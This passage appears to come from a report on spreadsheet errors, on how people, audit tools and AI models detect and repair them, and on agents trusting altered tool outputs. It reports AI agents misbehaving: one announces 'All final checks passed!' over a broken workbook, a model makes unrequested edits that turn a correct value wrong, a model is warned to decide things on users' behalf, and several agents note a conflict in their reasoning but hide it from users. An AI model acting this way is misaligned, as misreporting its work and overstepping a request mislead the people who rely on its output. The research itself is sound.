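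Exports and reports can remove still more. A plain text export keeps the displayed values but not the formulas behind them or the comments beside them. Units often appear only in a column heading or a note at the top of the sheet, so a figure of 1,480 under "thousands of dollars" becomes $1,480 when someone copies the cell without its heading. Dates are lost in the same way, so an exchange rate that was right on the day of the calculation looks like any other rate once it is in a different file. People can also misread a number that arrives with its label. Of the people interviewed by Caulkins and colleagues, 27% mentioned misinterpreted output.

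An agent that receives only the exported file may lack the information it needs to notice a problem. It may also find the same wrong amount in a payment list and a monthly report and take the match as confirmation, although both amounts came from the same spreadsheet.

### Public Health England's missing Covid-19 cases

In 2020, Public Health England (PHE) collected positive Covid-19 tests from laboratories and passed them to contact tracers. The process used an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and the transfer dropped any cases beyond that limit. PHE (2020) reported that 15,841 cases from September 25 to October 2 were missing from the daily figures, and that more than three-quarters of them should have appeared in the last three days of that period.

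PHE identified the problem overnight on October 2 and sent the missing cases to the tracers by 1 a.m. on October 3. The oldest had been missing for about a week. Because the laboratory results were intact, PHE could fix the problem by resending them, just as a corrupted tool result can be fixed by fetching it again. The people who tested positive had received their results and advice to isolate as normal. The harm came from tracers not contacting others who had been near those people.

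How much harm this did is disputed. An early study compared areas of England that happened to have many delayed cases with areas that had few, and attributed more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 additional deaths to the delay. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) used individual records instead. It compared 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 other cases from about the same days and followed two rounds of contacts, first the people near each case and then the people near any contact who became infected.

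Tracing took a median of six days after the test in the delayed group and three in the other. In the second round, where Findlater and colleagues expected the delay to matter most, 7.9% of contacts outside the household became infected in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the other. Most contacts, however, lived with the person who had tested positive, and among them infection was no more common in the delayed group. Hospital admission rates among second-round contacts were nearly identical, at 3.4% in the delayed group and 3.2% in the other, and deaths did not differ significantly.

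Both methods have weaknesses. Infections were already rising faster in some regions than in others, which could have inflated the estimate from the area comparison. Findlater and colleagues could follow only the contacts that people reported, and deaths were too rare for them to rule out a small effect. Several of the researchers worked for the agency that took over PHE's role in infectious disease. Still, they found only ten deaths within 28 days among about 40,000 known contacts in the delayed group. If the early estimate is right, nearly all the additional deaths must have been among people the tracers never recorded or further along the chains of infection. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of the UK evidence, included one natural experiment on the tracing failure, which it rated as high quality and "not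 suggestive" of an effect. It called the overall evidence on contact tracing inconclusive.

### JPMorgan's risk model

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trader in the bank's chief investment office had built up a huge position in them. According to Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013), the bank's own report partly blamed a formula error in a spreadsheet that calculated the office's value at risk. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period under normal market conditions.

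The spreadsheet measured changes in certain rates by subtracting the old rate from the new one and dividing by their sum. The model's designer had meant to divide by their average, which is half the sum, so every change came out half as large as it should have. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the model recorded a change of 20% instead of 40%. These understated changes made the portfolio look less risky.

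The error lowered the reported value at risk, which managers use to judge whether traders are taking too much risk. The low figure suited the traders, so they had little reason to question it. A risk committee had approved the new model with the error in it, and the error was discovered only after the losses had begun, months after the model went into use. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes a US Senate subcommittee, which found that the model had "flawed and untested components" and relied on staff to upload trading data by hand every day.

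It is unclear how much of the $6 billion loss the spreadsheet error caused, because value at risk only measures the risk of trades that people choose to make. The trade magazine CFO reports that the bank's task force also blamed an understaffed office, a risk committee that met infrequently and risk managers who didn't feel independent enough to challenge the traders. Someone might have limited the position earlier if the figure had been correct, but with so many other controls failing, it might have made no difference.

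### Wrong payments and contracts

The cause is clearer in smaller cases, though the sources give fewer details. The Canadian power company TransAlta reported a $24 million loss, which Pryor attributes to an error in pasting values into a spreadsheet. A large nonprofit told Caulkins and colleagues that it had relied for several years on a faulty worksheet for calculating return on investment. The worksheet affected contracts worth about $10 million, which is the value of the contracts, not the loss.

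The example in the same study most like an agent acting on bad data comes from a health insurer. Someone changed the units for prescription pills in a database, but a spreadsheet that used the data still expected the old units. The mismatch triggered automatic reimbursements that were too high. This could happen without a wrong number in either the database or the spreadsheet, and without anyone approving a wrong figure. Caulkins and colleagues don't report the amount, how long the overpayments lasted or how the insurer found them.

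These cases can't show how often errors cause losses. Companies and journalists are more likely to report a large loss than an error that someone caught in time. Even a rare kind of accident will also produce many examples, because so many organizations use spreadsheets.

### What managers said about their decisions

Caulkins and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by choosing people with no particular history of spreadsheet trouble. They found these people through personal and professional contacts in business, government and nonprofit organizations. All but one of the 45 had encountered spreadsheet errors, and most could describe an error that led directly to a loss or a bad decision. Some knew of managers who had lost their jobs over poor checking.

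Of the 44 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 considered spreadsheet errors a significant threat to decisions. Nine didn't use spreadsheets very directly in decisions, so they had less reason to worry. The other ten used them for decisions and had seen errors but were not especially worried. Concern was most common in private companies, at 77%, compared with 56% in nonprofits and 38% in the public sector. These groups had only 13 to 18 members each, so the differences are uncertain.

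The less worried managers mostly relied on what else they knew. Almost everyone in the study quickly checked whether final figures looked reasonable, which some called a "sniff test". Several believed that an experienced person would notice a large error this way and that a small one wouldn't change the decision, or would do little harm if it did. Others pointed out that a spreadsheet was only one input. A financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision" and the spreadsheet a tool, "not an arbiter". Many decisions also took months and involved several people and sources, so one wrong figure rarely determined the outcome.

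This fits an experiment by Willemain and colleagues, whom Caulkins and colleagues quote as finding a "robust human ability to overcome flawed decision support". It also helps explain why no interviewee thought the share of bad decisions came close to the share of spreadsheets with errors. An investment committee can reject a forecast that conflicts with what its members know about a market.

The protection depends on someone exercising that judgment. Caulkins and colleagues note an exception for spreadsheet-based programs that generated bills automatically, where the spreadsheet essentially made the decision. An agent that reads an amount and pays it is much more like those programs than like an executive weighing a forecast. The managers' exemption for small errors also doesn't apply to payments. A figure that is 3% too high may not change a decision to invest, but it makes a payment 3%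 too high.

Even for human decisions, the interviews may understate the harm from spreadsheet errors. Managers can report only the errors they learned about, and a bad decision based on an undiscovered error may look like bad luck. At least eight people said that important spreadsheets sometimes got less review than others, because the work was urgent or confidential or because a senior executive had done it alone. One analyst found a modeling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of the board presentation. A formula pointed to a blank cell, which removed a significant part of the analysis, and the result had already passed many quick plausibility checks.

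## How well people, audit software and AI models find spreadsheet errors

An analyst found a modeling error on the night of a board presentation, after it had passed many quick checks. Experiments can measure the share of errors that a more careful review finds (the detection rate), because the researchers know where the errors are. A high detection rate isn't enough if the reviewer also flags many correct cells (false alarms) or replaces a wrong value with another wrong one. Few studies measure detection rates, false alarms and wrong corrections together.

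### Human reviewers

In most of these experiments, researchers plant the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko used accidental errors instead. Business students each built a two-year income statement. Other students then inspected one file each, knowing only that it might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors in the 44 files, or 56%.

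Most of the errors (81 of the 97) were planning errors, in which the builder had the wrong calculation in mind. The inspectors found 48% of these, and 69% of the execution errors, in which the builder had the right plan but entered it wrongly. Execution errors may be easier to find because they often leave something odd on the sheet, while a wrong plan carried out neatly can look right. But there were only 16 execution errors, so the gap could be due to chance.

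Experiments with planted errors give similar results on average. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2014) cites eight experiments in which 982 participants found 63% of the errors. Individual studies vary widely. *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko and Halverson, 1996) mentions three experiments in which people found between 16% and 56% of errors. In a 2004 test by Warren Anderson, 65 people who averaged almost seven years of spreadsheet experience found 37%.

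Practice may make reviewers faster without making them more thorough. In a study by Galletta and colleagues, MBA students with more than 250 hours of spreadsheet experience at work finished sooner than those with little or none, but their detection rate was not significantly higher. Professional software engineers also find only about 40% to 60% of errors when they inspect code on their own, so the low rates aren't just a result of testing students.

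If 1% of a spreadsheet's cells are wrong and a reviewer finds and correctly fixes 63% of the errors, the cell error rate falls to 0.37%. If errors are independent, the chance that a result based on 100 cells is wrong falls from 63% to 31%. An agent that uses such results would still often use a wrong one.

### Reviewing in groups

Reviewers find more spreadsheet errors in groups than alone. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students looked for eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If each group member had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, groups would be expected to find about 95%.

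The groups found no new errors when they met, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. Panko therefore questioned whether the meetings were necessary, since someone could combine the members' three lists instead.

If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, together they would find about 95% of the errors (1 − 0.37³). The groups found fewer, probably because some errors are hard for everyone. Adding reviewers who think alike therefore helps less than you would expect from their individual detection rates.

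In a 1996 experiment by Panko and Halverson, people who built spreadsheets alone got 5.6% of cells wrong, pairs got 3.8% wrong and groups of four got 1.9% wrong. The difference between pairs and individuals was not statistically significant. Some advice on group review misreads these results as measuring how well groups find errors in existing spreadsheets. CompAct (2008), a Society of Actuaries newsletter, reports that groups of four improve on individuals' error detection by about two-thirds and that pairs hardly improve on it, which matches the differences in error rates from the experiment.

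That experiment does show which errors colleagues tend to catch as they work. Groups were very good at avoiding omissions and did well on logic errors that one member could easily prove to the others. They did poorly on logic errors that were hard to prove, where a member could be right and still fail to persuade anyone. They missed mechanical errors because the other members were often looking away when someone typed.

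Agreement in a group is not a good sign of accuracy either. *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (Panko and Halverson, 2001), a later spreadsheet-building experiment, found that groups of three were more likely to make errors if their work went smoothly and they were satisfied with how they had worked together.

### Audit programs

Audit programs, also called static analysis tools, look for suspicious cells without any information about the spreadsheet's purpose. Typical warning signs are a number stored as text, a formula that differs from its neighbors, and a total that leaves out an adjacent row. The program flags the cell, and a person decides whether it is wrong. Some programs also draw a map of the sheet showing which cells contain matching formulas.

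Aurigemma and Panko compare spreadsheet audit programs to spell checkers, which catch "theb" but not "them" when the writer meant "then". They tested Excel's built-in Error Check and the commercial product Spreadsheet Professional on the same 97 errors. Five students ran both programs and recorded whether each error received a useful flag. The students already knew where the errors were, and were told to count a flag if it was even slightly likely to help an inspector.

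With 97 errors, five students and two programs, there were 970 chances for a useful flag, and the students recorded five (0.52%). This rate understates the programs' performance because it counts each error ten times. All five flags came from one student and concerned different errors, so by that student's judgment the programs caught 5 of 97 errors, or about 5%. That is still very low, but it is the better figure to compare with the human inspectors' 56%.

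Audit software that looks for irregularities finds nothing to flag when a formula is wrong in the same way in every row. Suppose a clerk leaves a discount out of the formula for the amount due on each invoice, then copies the formula down all 10,000 rows. Every formula matches its neighbors, every reference points to a filled cell and every result is a plausible amount. The file looks like one from a company that gets no discounts. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to know about the discount from a contract or a price list.

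Audit programs did much better in tests with planted errors. Nixon and O'Hara put 17 errors into a version of a real corporate spreadsheet in 2001, and the four programs they tested scored between 27% and 84%. Anderson ran 11 programs on a sheet with 15 planted errors. The programs averaged 27%, compared with 37% for people, but each was better at different errors:

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
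|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers the wrong range | 57% | 9% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |

The last row is the most relevant to the typed amounts in the invoice file, because a program that checks formulas can't detect that $14,800 should be $1,480.

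Aurigemma and Panko argue that researchers tend to plant errors that are easy to define, which are also the ones audit programs are designed to detect. Neither test's errors were chosen according to how often people make each kind, and neither test included many omissions or misunderstandings of the business.

The audit of 50 working spreadsheets by Powell, Baker and Lawson suggests the opposite. Maps and automatic tests revealed about four-fifths of the errors the auditors found, while reading the remaining formulas revealed only 17.8%. But these are shares of the errors found, so if the auditors missed many planning errors, the share for maps and tests will look too high.

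The student test was also unfair to the programs because it left out the maps, which revealed 43% of the errors found in the working spreadsheets. Maps probably help more in large files than in a two-year income statement, because an odd formula stands out in a long run of copied ones. Audit programs therefore seem useful for finding broken patterns in a big spreadsheet, but they can't show that its calculations are right.

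*ExceLint* (2019) describes a newer program that uses statistics to look for broken patterns. It treats a sheet as rectangular blocks of related formulas and flags formulas that disrupt the blocks in surprising ways. If 9,999 rows multiply the quantity and price in their own row, and one row uses the price from the row above, that row splits the block.

The researchers tested ExceLint on a benchmark of 70 workbooks that others had assembled. Its median precision (the share of flags that point to real errors) and median recall (the detection rate) were both 100%. These medians overstate how well ExceLint performs, because it flagged nothing in 33 of the 70 workbooks and so raised no false alarms there. Its mean precision, as adjusted by the researchers, was 63.7%, compared with 19.6% for an earlier program called CUSTODES. Its recall for formula errors was 62.1%, about the same as a human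 inspector's detection rate for planted errors. When the same mistake runs through every row, ExceLint has no break in the pattern to flag.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence gives spreadsheet builders little reason to inspect their work, and it is hard to correct. After the first experiment in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko showed one class that 86% of the students who worked alone had made an error. He then asked those students to raise their hands if they thought they had done the task correctly, and well over half did.

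Fixing errors along the way can make people too confident in their spreadsheets. In the second experiment, 55 students each built two spreadsheets. On average, they estimated a 49% chance of making an error before they started and 38% afterward, perhaps because they had corrected some mistakes and took this as a sign that few remained.

Panko had also warned about half of the students that 80% of earlier participants had made an error on one task and 40% on the other. Even with the warning, only 25% got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% of the other students. Those percentages represent about seven students and two, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

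Experience reduces overconfidence only when people learn how often they are wrong. Panko cites research in which expert bridge players judged their chances well, because they see their results after every hand, while blackjack dealers judged theirs no better than other people. Spreadsheet builders rarely get such feedback because few of them test their work. A spreadsheet's appearance can also mislead people. Reithel and colleagues found that people trusted long, well-formatted spreadsheets more than short or untidy ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors.

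An AI model that builds a spreadsheet can also report success too early. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes an agent that built a financial model of the retailer TJX. The agent fixed two faults that had stopped its code, printed "All final checks passed!" and delivered a workbook with 14 Excel errors. It had checked that the code ran, but not that the finished workbook calculated properly.

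### Review practices

The usual practices for reviewing spreadsheets catch different errors, so one can't simply replace another.

In cell-by-cell inspection, reviewers read every formula and compare it with what the spreadsheet is supposed to do. Software companies often inspect code using a method that Michael Fagan published in 1976. A team that knows the program well inspects about 100 lines per session and spends at most about two hours each on preparation and the meeting, because people find fewer errors when they hurry or get tired. One round usually finds 60% to 80% of a program's errors, so companies hold several. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) suggests dividing a spreadsheet into modules small enough to inspect and testing each one before combining them.

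Inspecting a spreadsheet for errors takes many hours. In Panko's experience, a commercial inspection takes three to five people, who each spend about 50 hours on it. The US Army Corps of Engineers began to require team inspections of new planning models after opponents found errors in its models and legal trouble followed. Each of these inspections takes a few hundred hours.

**Test cases with known answers.** A tester enters chosen inputs, works out the right result separately and compares it with the spreadsheet's result. This can reveal that a formula leaves out a discount, even if every row uses the same formula, provided the tester knows about the discount. If the spreadsheet is complex, the tester may have to build a second one to get the right answer, and there can be too many combinations of inputs to test them all. Test cases also don't check the data that staff typed into the real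 file.

In **reconciliation to an outside total**, a reviewer compares a total with one from an independent source. If a supplier's statement shows that the company owes $13,320 less than the invoice file does, someone may have typed $14,800 instead of $1,480. The comparison doesn't show which row is wrong, and it misses errors that cancel out. It also fails if the outside total comes from the same file. Reviewers can also compare counts. Public Health England could have noticed its missing Covid-19 cases by comparing the number of rows that went into the transfer with the number that came out.

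Input validation makes a spreadsheet reject entries that break a rule, such as an account number with too few digits or an amount above a limit. This stops impossible values but not wrong values that are plausible. For example, a limit of $20,000 doesn't stop a mistaken entry of $14,800. The software that runs an agent can apply similar rules again before the agent writes any data.

People rarely test spreadsheets as thoroughly as software, perhaps partly because a faulty program often crashes, while a faulty spreadsheet usually just shows a wrong number.

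### AI reviewers and false alarms

An AI model can in principle combine the strengths of audit programs and people, because it can read every cell and may also know that an invoice usually includes tax or that a balance sheet should balance. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) reports a small test, part of a benchmark called FLARE, in which 20 AI models looked for 12 errors planted in a spreadsheet for a computer chip factory. Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, GPT-4.5 found 11 and the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, found two.

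The 20 models found 67% of the errors on average, close to the 63% that people found in the eight earlier experiments. The models had different weaknesses from people. The advanced models were generally good at finding wrong references in formulas, but many models missed obviously odd numbers. All of these models are now old, and a test on one small sheet can't show how well they would do on a large workbook. The scores also count only errors found, so a model could get full marks even if it also flagged many correct cells as errors.

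*Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI models rarely raised false alarms on correct financial statements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also good at noticing that a statement didn't match the transactions behind it, but much worse at naming the type of error. Performance fell further when a statement contained several errors. A model that notices a problem may therefore be unable to say what should change.

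*FinVerBench* (2026) shows that a detection rate can be misleading without a false alarm rate. It tested models on both correct financial statements and ones altered to contain errors. In seven runs, a model labeled every statement as wrong. Its detection rate was 100%, but its answers were useless because it also rejected every correct statement. Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 observable errors and raised no false alarms on 43 correct statements.

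False alarms matter more in a file where most cells are right. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 invoice amounts are wrong, and a reviewer flags 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. They will flag 90 wrong amounts and 198 right ones, so more than two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms. Human auditors can face the same problem. Most of the issues that Powell and colleagues raised in their audit of 25 spreadsheets weren't errors. Those auditors could ask the developers, but an AI reviewer with permission to edit the file might immediately change cells that were already right.

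### SpreadsheetBench 2

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests repair as well as detection. Finance professionals planted ten types of errors in correct workbooks, most of which were for valuing companies and similar work. The benchmark has 100 of these debugging tasks, and their workbooks average 21.1 sheets and have as many as 99. The instructions don't identify the wrong cells. One instruction is to "audit and fix this file thoroughly", with a list of kinds of problems the file may contain.

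Finding errors in a spreadsheet is much harder than making an edit that someone has already specified. Sigurðarson (2026) reports in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* that an agent from the software company GRID scored 91.25% in July 2026 on a checked set of 400 tasks from the older SpreadsheetBench. Those tasks come from questions in online Excel forums, so each request describes what the user wants done.

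Claude Opus 4.6 did best at debugging in the newer benchmark. It fully repaired 12% of the workbooks and got 50.38% of the target cells right on average. GPT-5.2 fully repaired 8% of the workbooks and averaged 39.07% of the target cells, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fully repaired 7% and averaged 41.86%. The leaderboard published with Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench* dates the full-repair scores to March 26, 2026.

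The two scores are far apart because they measure different things. The cell score is the share of target cells that end up with the right value. Target cells are those whose value or formula has to change, and a debugging task has an average of 657 of them. A full repair requires every cell in the workbook to match the experts' corrected version, including cells that were right at the start, so a single remaining error or harmful change is enough to fail.

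That requirement lowers the score quickly. If a workbook contained three errors and a model had an independent 50% chance of fixing each one, it would fix all three only 12.5% of the time. In real tasks, one wrong formula can spoil hundreds of cells that depend on it, so a single repair may correct hundreds of target cells. A cell score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the model found half of the errors.

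In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find amounts counted twice in a 13-sheet financial model. It identified all three errors but fixed only two. It left the third alone, grouping it with patterns that might have been intentional. Claude got about 90% of the target cells right but still failed the task.

In another task, it had to correct the font colors that distinguish typed inputs from formulas. It missed the required changes and made others that nobody had asked for. In one cell, where only the color was wrong, it changed the value from -0.3 to 0.3. This is worse than an ordinary false alarm because it replaces a correct number with a wrong one that an agent reading the file later would have no reason to doubt.

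The cell scores varied widely by type of error:

| Type of error | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plus or minus sign | 86.6% | 20.3% | 39.9% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 57.6% | 48.3% | 44.9% |
| Reference that shifts wrongly when copied | 56.5% | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| Inconsistent color coding | 48.5% | 61.9% | 39.4% |
| Mixed units | 45.0% | 31.9% | 20.9% |
| Wrong reference to another sheet | 43.7% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
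| Amount counted twice | 40.3% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| Number typed into a formula | 39.5% | 31.3% | 24.0% |
| Average over the wrong cells | 27.3% | 37.7% | 17.9% |
| Visible error message, such as #REF! | 18.4% | 22.3% | 11.0% |

The last row shows the difference between detection and repair most clearly. Excel marks these cells with an error message, so finding them takes no skill, yet the three models averaged only 17% on them, their lowest average for any type of error. A #REF! message means a formula's reference to a cell is no longer valid. To repair the formula, a model has to work out which cell it referred to, sometimes by tracing calculations across several sheets. With 100 tasks and ten types of error, each percentage is probably based on few workbooks, so small differences between models mean little.

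The designers used AI to analyze Claude Opus 4.6's failures across the whole benchmark. The most common causes were inspecting too little before editing and changing the wrong cells. These failures resemble human reviewers' difficulty with planning errors, since both tasks require understanding what the spreadsheet is supposed to do.

The full-repair score may sometimes be too strict. The designers acknowledge that exact matching can reject a solution that is equivalent to theirs but written differently. A model asked broadly to fix bad practices may also make a sensible change that the experts didn't make. A partial repair would probably still be useful to a company if a person checked it, but an agent that pays from the file right away needs every amount it uses to be correct.

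### Newer models

Scores published in July 2026 show little overall progress on SpreadsheetBench 2. Moonshot AI reported overall scores of 34.8% for its Kimi K3 model, 34.7% for Claude Fable 5, 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 (Kimi, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 34.89% in March. These scores combine debugging with building spreadsheets and making charts, so a model could have improved at debugging without scoring higher overall.

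The comparison is also uncertain because the models in July ran in different agent software from those in March, and that software can greatly affect accuracy. When the benchmark's designers ran the model GLM-5 in four agent programs on 50 tasks, its accuracy ranged from 8.66% to 15.45%.

A newer benchmark, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), suggests that models have become much better at reading workbooks. It gave models 70 requests from professionals, each with a complete spreadsheet file. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 30.3%. The professionals based each task on work that AI models had previously failed at, so the scores are a poor guide to how well models handle routine requests.

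Some tasks in GDP.xlsx require skills related to finding errors, though GDP.xlsx doesn't test whether a model can find all the errors in a file. In 24 of the tasks, the model has to choose the right source, for example when a summary total leaves out a row. In 14, it has to recognize that the request contains a wrong figure or that the file lacks the information to answer part of the request. Reading a workbook better should help a reviewer notice inconsistencies between its parts.

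A more capable reviewer may also be more likely to make changes without asking. Kimi warns that Kimi K3 "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when it encounters minor problems or unclear instructions, and recommends setting explicit limits. For spreadsheet review, users could let the model flag cells and propose corrections, but not change the original values until someone has checked them against an invoice or another outside record.

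## What agents do when a tool returns wrong data

An agent that pays invoices asks a tool for an amount, gets a number and goes on to the next step. It isn't reviewing the file, and nobody has warned it about errors. Yang and colleagues measured how often agents use a wrong value in that situation. They tested 14 models with three tools, one at a time. They changed only the part of each return that mattered for the answer, then checked whether the agent passed the wrong content on to the user.

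### How the researchers altered the returns

Agents answered 418 factual questions by searching the web with their own queries. Before an agent saw the results, another model rewrote them so that a wrong answer fit naturally into the text. Some wrong answers were plausible: real values that had once been right or were easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Others were answers to unrelated questions, so a result might give the chancellor's name as "11". A third group consisted of invented names and absurd numbers.

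A sub-agent is a second AI model to which an agent delegates part of its work. In this test, agents had to summarize documents, and for each document the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary without the original text. In one version, the researchers replaced a main claim in the summary with a false one. For example, they changed the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, to say that the design relies on convolution instead of attention. In another version, they kept every true claim and added a false one.

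A code executor runs a program the agent has written and returns its output. Agents used one to calculate 300 expressions, such as products and logarithms, and the researchers multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. In the plausible version, the result was too large or too small by a factor of 1.01 to 2. In the other version, the factor was between about 2 and 101. Half of the changes also reversed the sign.

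The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contained the wrong value, counting only runs in which a tool returned it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

### How often agents used the wrong value

The table gives averages across the 14 models for plausible errors.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
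|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

No model resisted wrong results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the wrong code results but 67.7% of the wrong search results. GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4% and 83.4%, respectively.

The sub-agent figure probably understates how much agents trusted the summaries, because an agent can leave out a claim even when it trusts the summary. When six of the models received correct summaries, they included the true claim in only 68.1% of cases. Complete trust would therefore have produced an adoption rate of around 68%, not 100%.

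Agents adopted fewer wrong results when the error was easy to see. They adopted 56.3% of plausible wrong code results that kept the right sign, but 14.7% of those that reversed it. They also adopted fewer wrong sums (13.0%) than wrong logarithms (57.1%), probably because a model can check a sum without help. The tenfold error in the invoice example, $14,800 instead of $1,480, falls within the range of the larger errors, which agents adopted 24.5% of the time.

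Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on 90 questions with four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. The models adopted 49% to 59% of plausible wrong answers and had override rates of 33% to 40%. The sample was small, so these rates are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate of 33%, for example, has a margin of error from 14% to 55%. Still, the difference from the weaker models' average is large enough to suggest that stronger models resist wrong answers somewhat better.

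Errors did more damage when a task needed two tools. In 54 tasks, six models had to find a literary fact, use it to pick a value from a table and do a calculation with that value. When the tools returned correct data, the models got more than 98% of the tasks right. When the researchers altered what the tools returned for both the fact and the calculation, accuracy fell to 19.8% for agents that used search and 26.2% for agents that used a sub-agent.

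### When the user supplies the number

Six of the models also received the wrong code results without calling a tool. The adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8% when the user's message stated the number, and to 3.8% when the number appeared under a heading for background context. The models could evidently do most of these calculations themselves, but they often adopted the executor's wrong result instead.

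The two versions differed in more than the source of the number. In the tool version, agents were told to use the executor to solve the problem, which may have discouraged them from working out the answer themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the versions also differed in tool access and in the structure of the exchange.

The adoption rate for search results showed no such drop. It was 75.4% when the results came through the tool, 77.4% when the user supplied them and 82.7% when they appeared as context. A model can redo a calculation, but it can't look up a fact without a tool, so it has less to check a wrong fact against.

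### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents that used a wrong value rarely warned the user that it might be wrong. In the search and code tests, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a wrong value included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, which gave one in about half of the search answers where it adopted a wrong value. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

Many agents seemed to notice a problem. Nearly every model ran code more often when the results were wrong. The researchers had another model read the reasoning six of the models produced just before their final answers. In the code test, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they then gave the wrong number. They mentioned the correct number in 73% and 64% of those runs.

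Some of these conflicts may have been minor, because the count included remarks about rounding and formatting. It is harder to explain why an agent would write down the right number and then report a different one. Mentions of conflicts were much less common with the two GPT models (4% and 14% of runs), but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out doubts.

Rerunning the code couldn't fix the error, because the researchers applied the same factor every time. A sum with an obvious answer, such as 2 + 2, would have exposed the error because it would also have come out wrong.

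### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested each of three instructions on six models. "Compare" told the agent to check the tool's result against what it already knew. "Verify" told it to look for independent evidence when the two conflicted. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user. The accuracy figures in the table cover only cases where the tool returned correct information.

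| Instruction | Search: adoption | Search: accuracy | Sub-agent: adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy | Code: adoption | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 68.1% | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 63.7% | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 69.9% | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 38.6% | 99.9% |

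The "Compare" instruction reduced adoption of wrong information the most for search and sub-agents, but it also made agents less accurate when the information was correct. Part of its apparent benefit in search came from the two rates covering different sets of questions. On matched questions, it reduced adoption by 5.3 percentage points and accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points. Even if every avoided error became a right answer, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 38% of search results were wrong.

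"Verify" lowered adoption of wrong search results by 4.0 points on matched questions, with no measurable loss of accuracy, so it could be worth using even when errors are rare. Its effect depended on the model. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of wrong code results from 60.4% to 31.3% but didn't help that model with search. Even with the best instruction, the six models still adopted about two-thirds of the plausible wrong search results.

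Reliability labels had a small effect on how often agents adopted wrong values. The researchers labeled the altered search results and told agents to take the labels into account. Agents adopted 70.3% of wrong values labeled "low" reliability and 74.9% of those labeled "high", compared with 75.4% without a label. They adopted wrong values about as often when the named source was Reuters or Wikipedia as when it was Reddit or X. The labels had no clear effect when the instructions didn't mention them. The researchers labeled only wrong results, so the test doesn't show how often a "low" label would make agents reject correct ones.

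Further training did little good and sometimes made agents worse. The researchers trained three models on search examples, using several methods:

- **Direct preference optimization** trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which is better. Here the better response resisted the wrong search result. Adoption fell in all three models, but by 4.7 points at most, and the model with that reduction lost 1.7 points of accuracy on correct results.
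- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to imitate successful examples. For GPT-OSS-20B, it raised adoption by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy on correct results by 11.0 points. Adding examples of agents resisting wrong results left both figures almost as bad.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded correct answers. It largely preserved accuracy on correct results, but adoption fell in only one of the three models.

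For a fourth model, the researchers tried distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's output. Accuracy on correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly. All of these training runs used small datasets, most with a few hundred examples, so they can't show what a developer could achieve with much more data.

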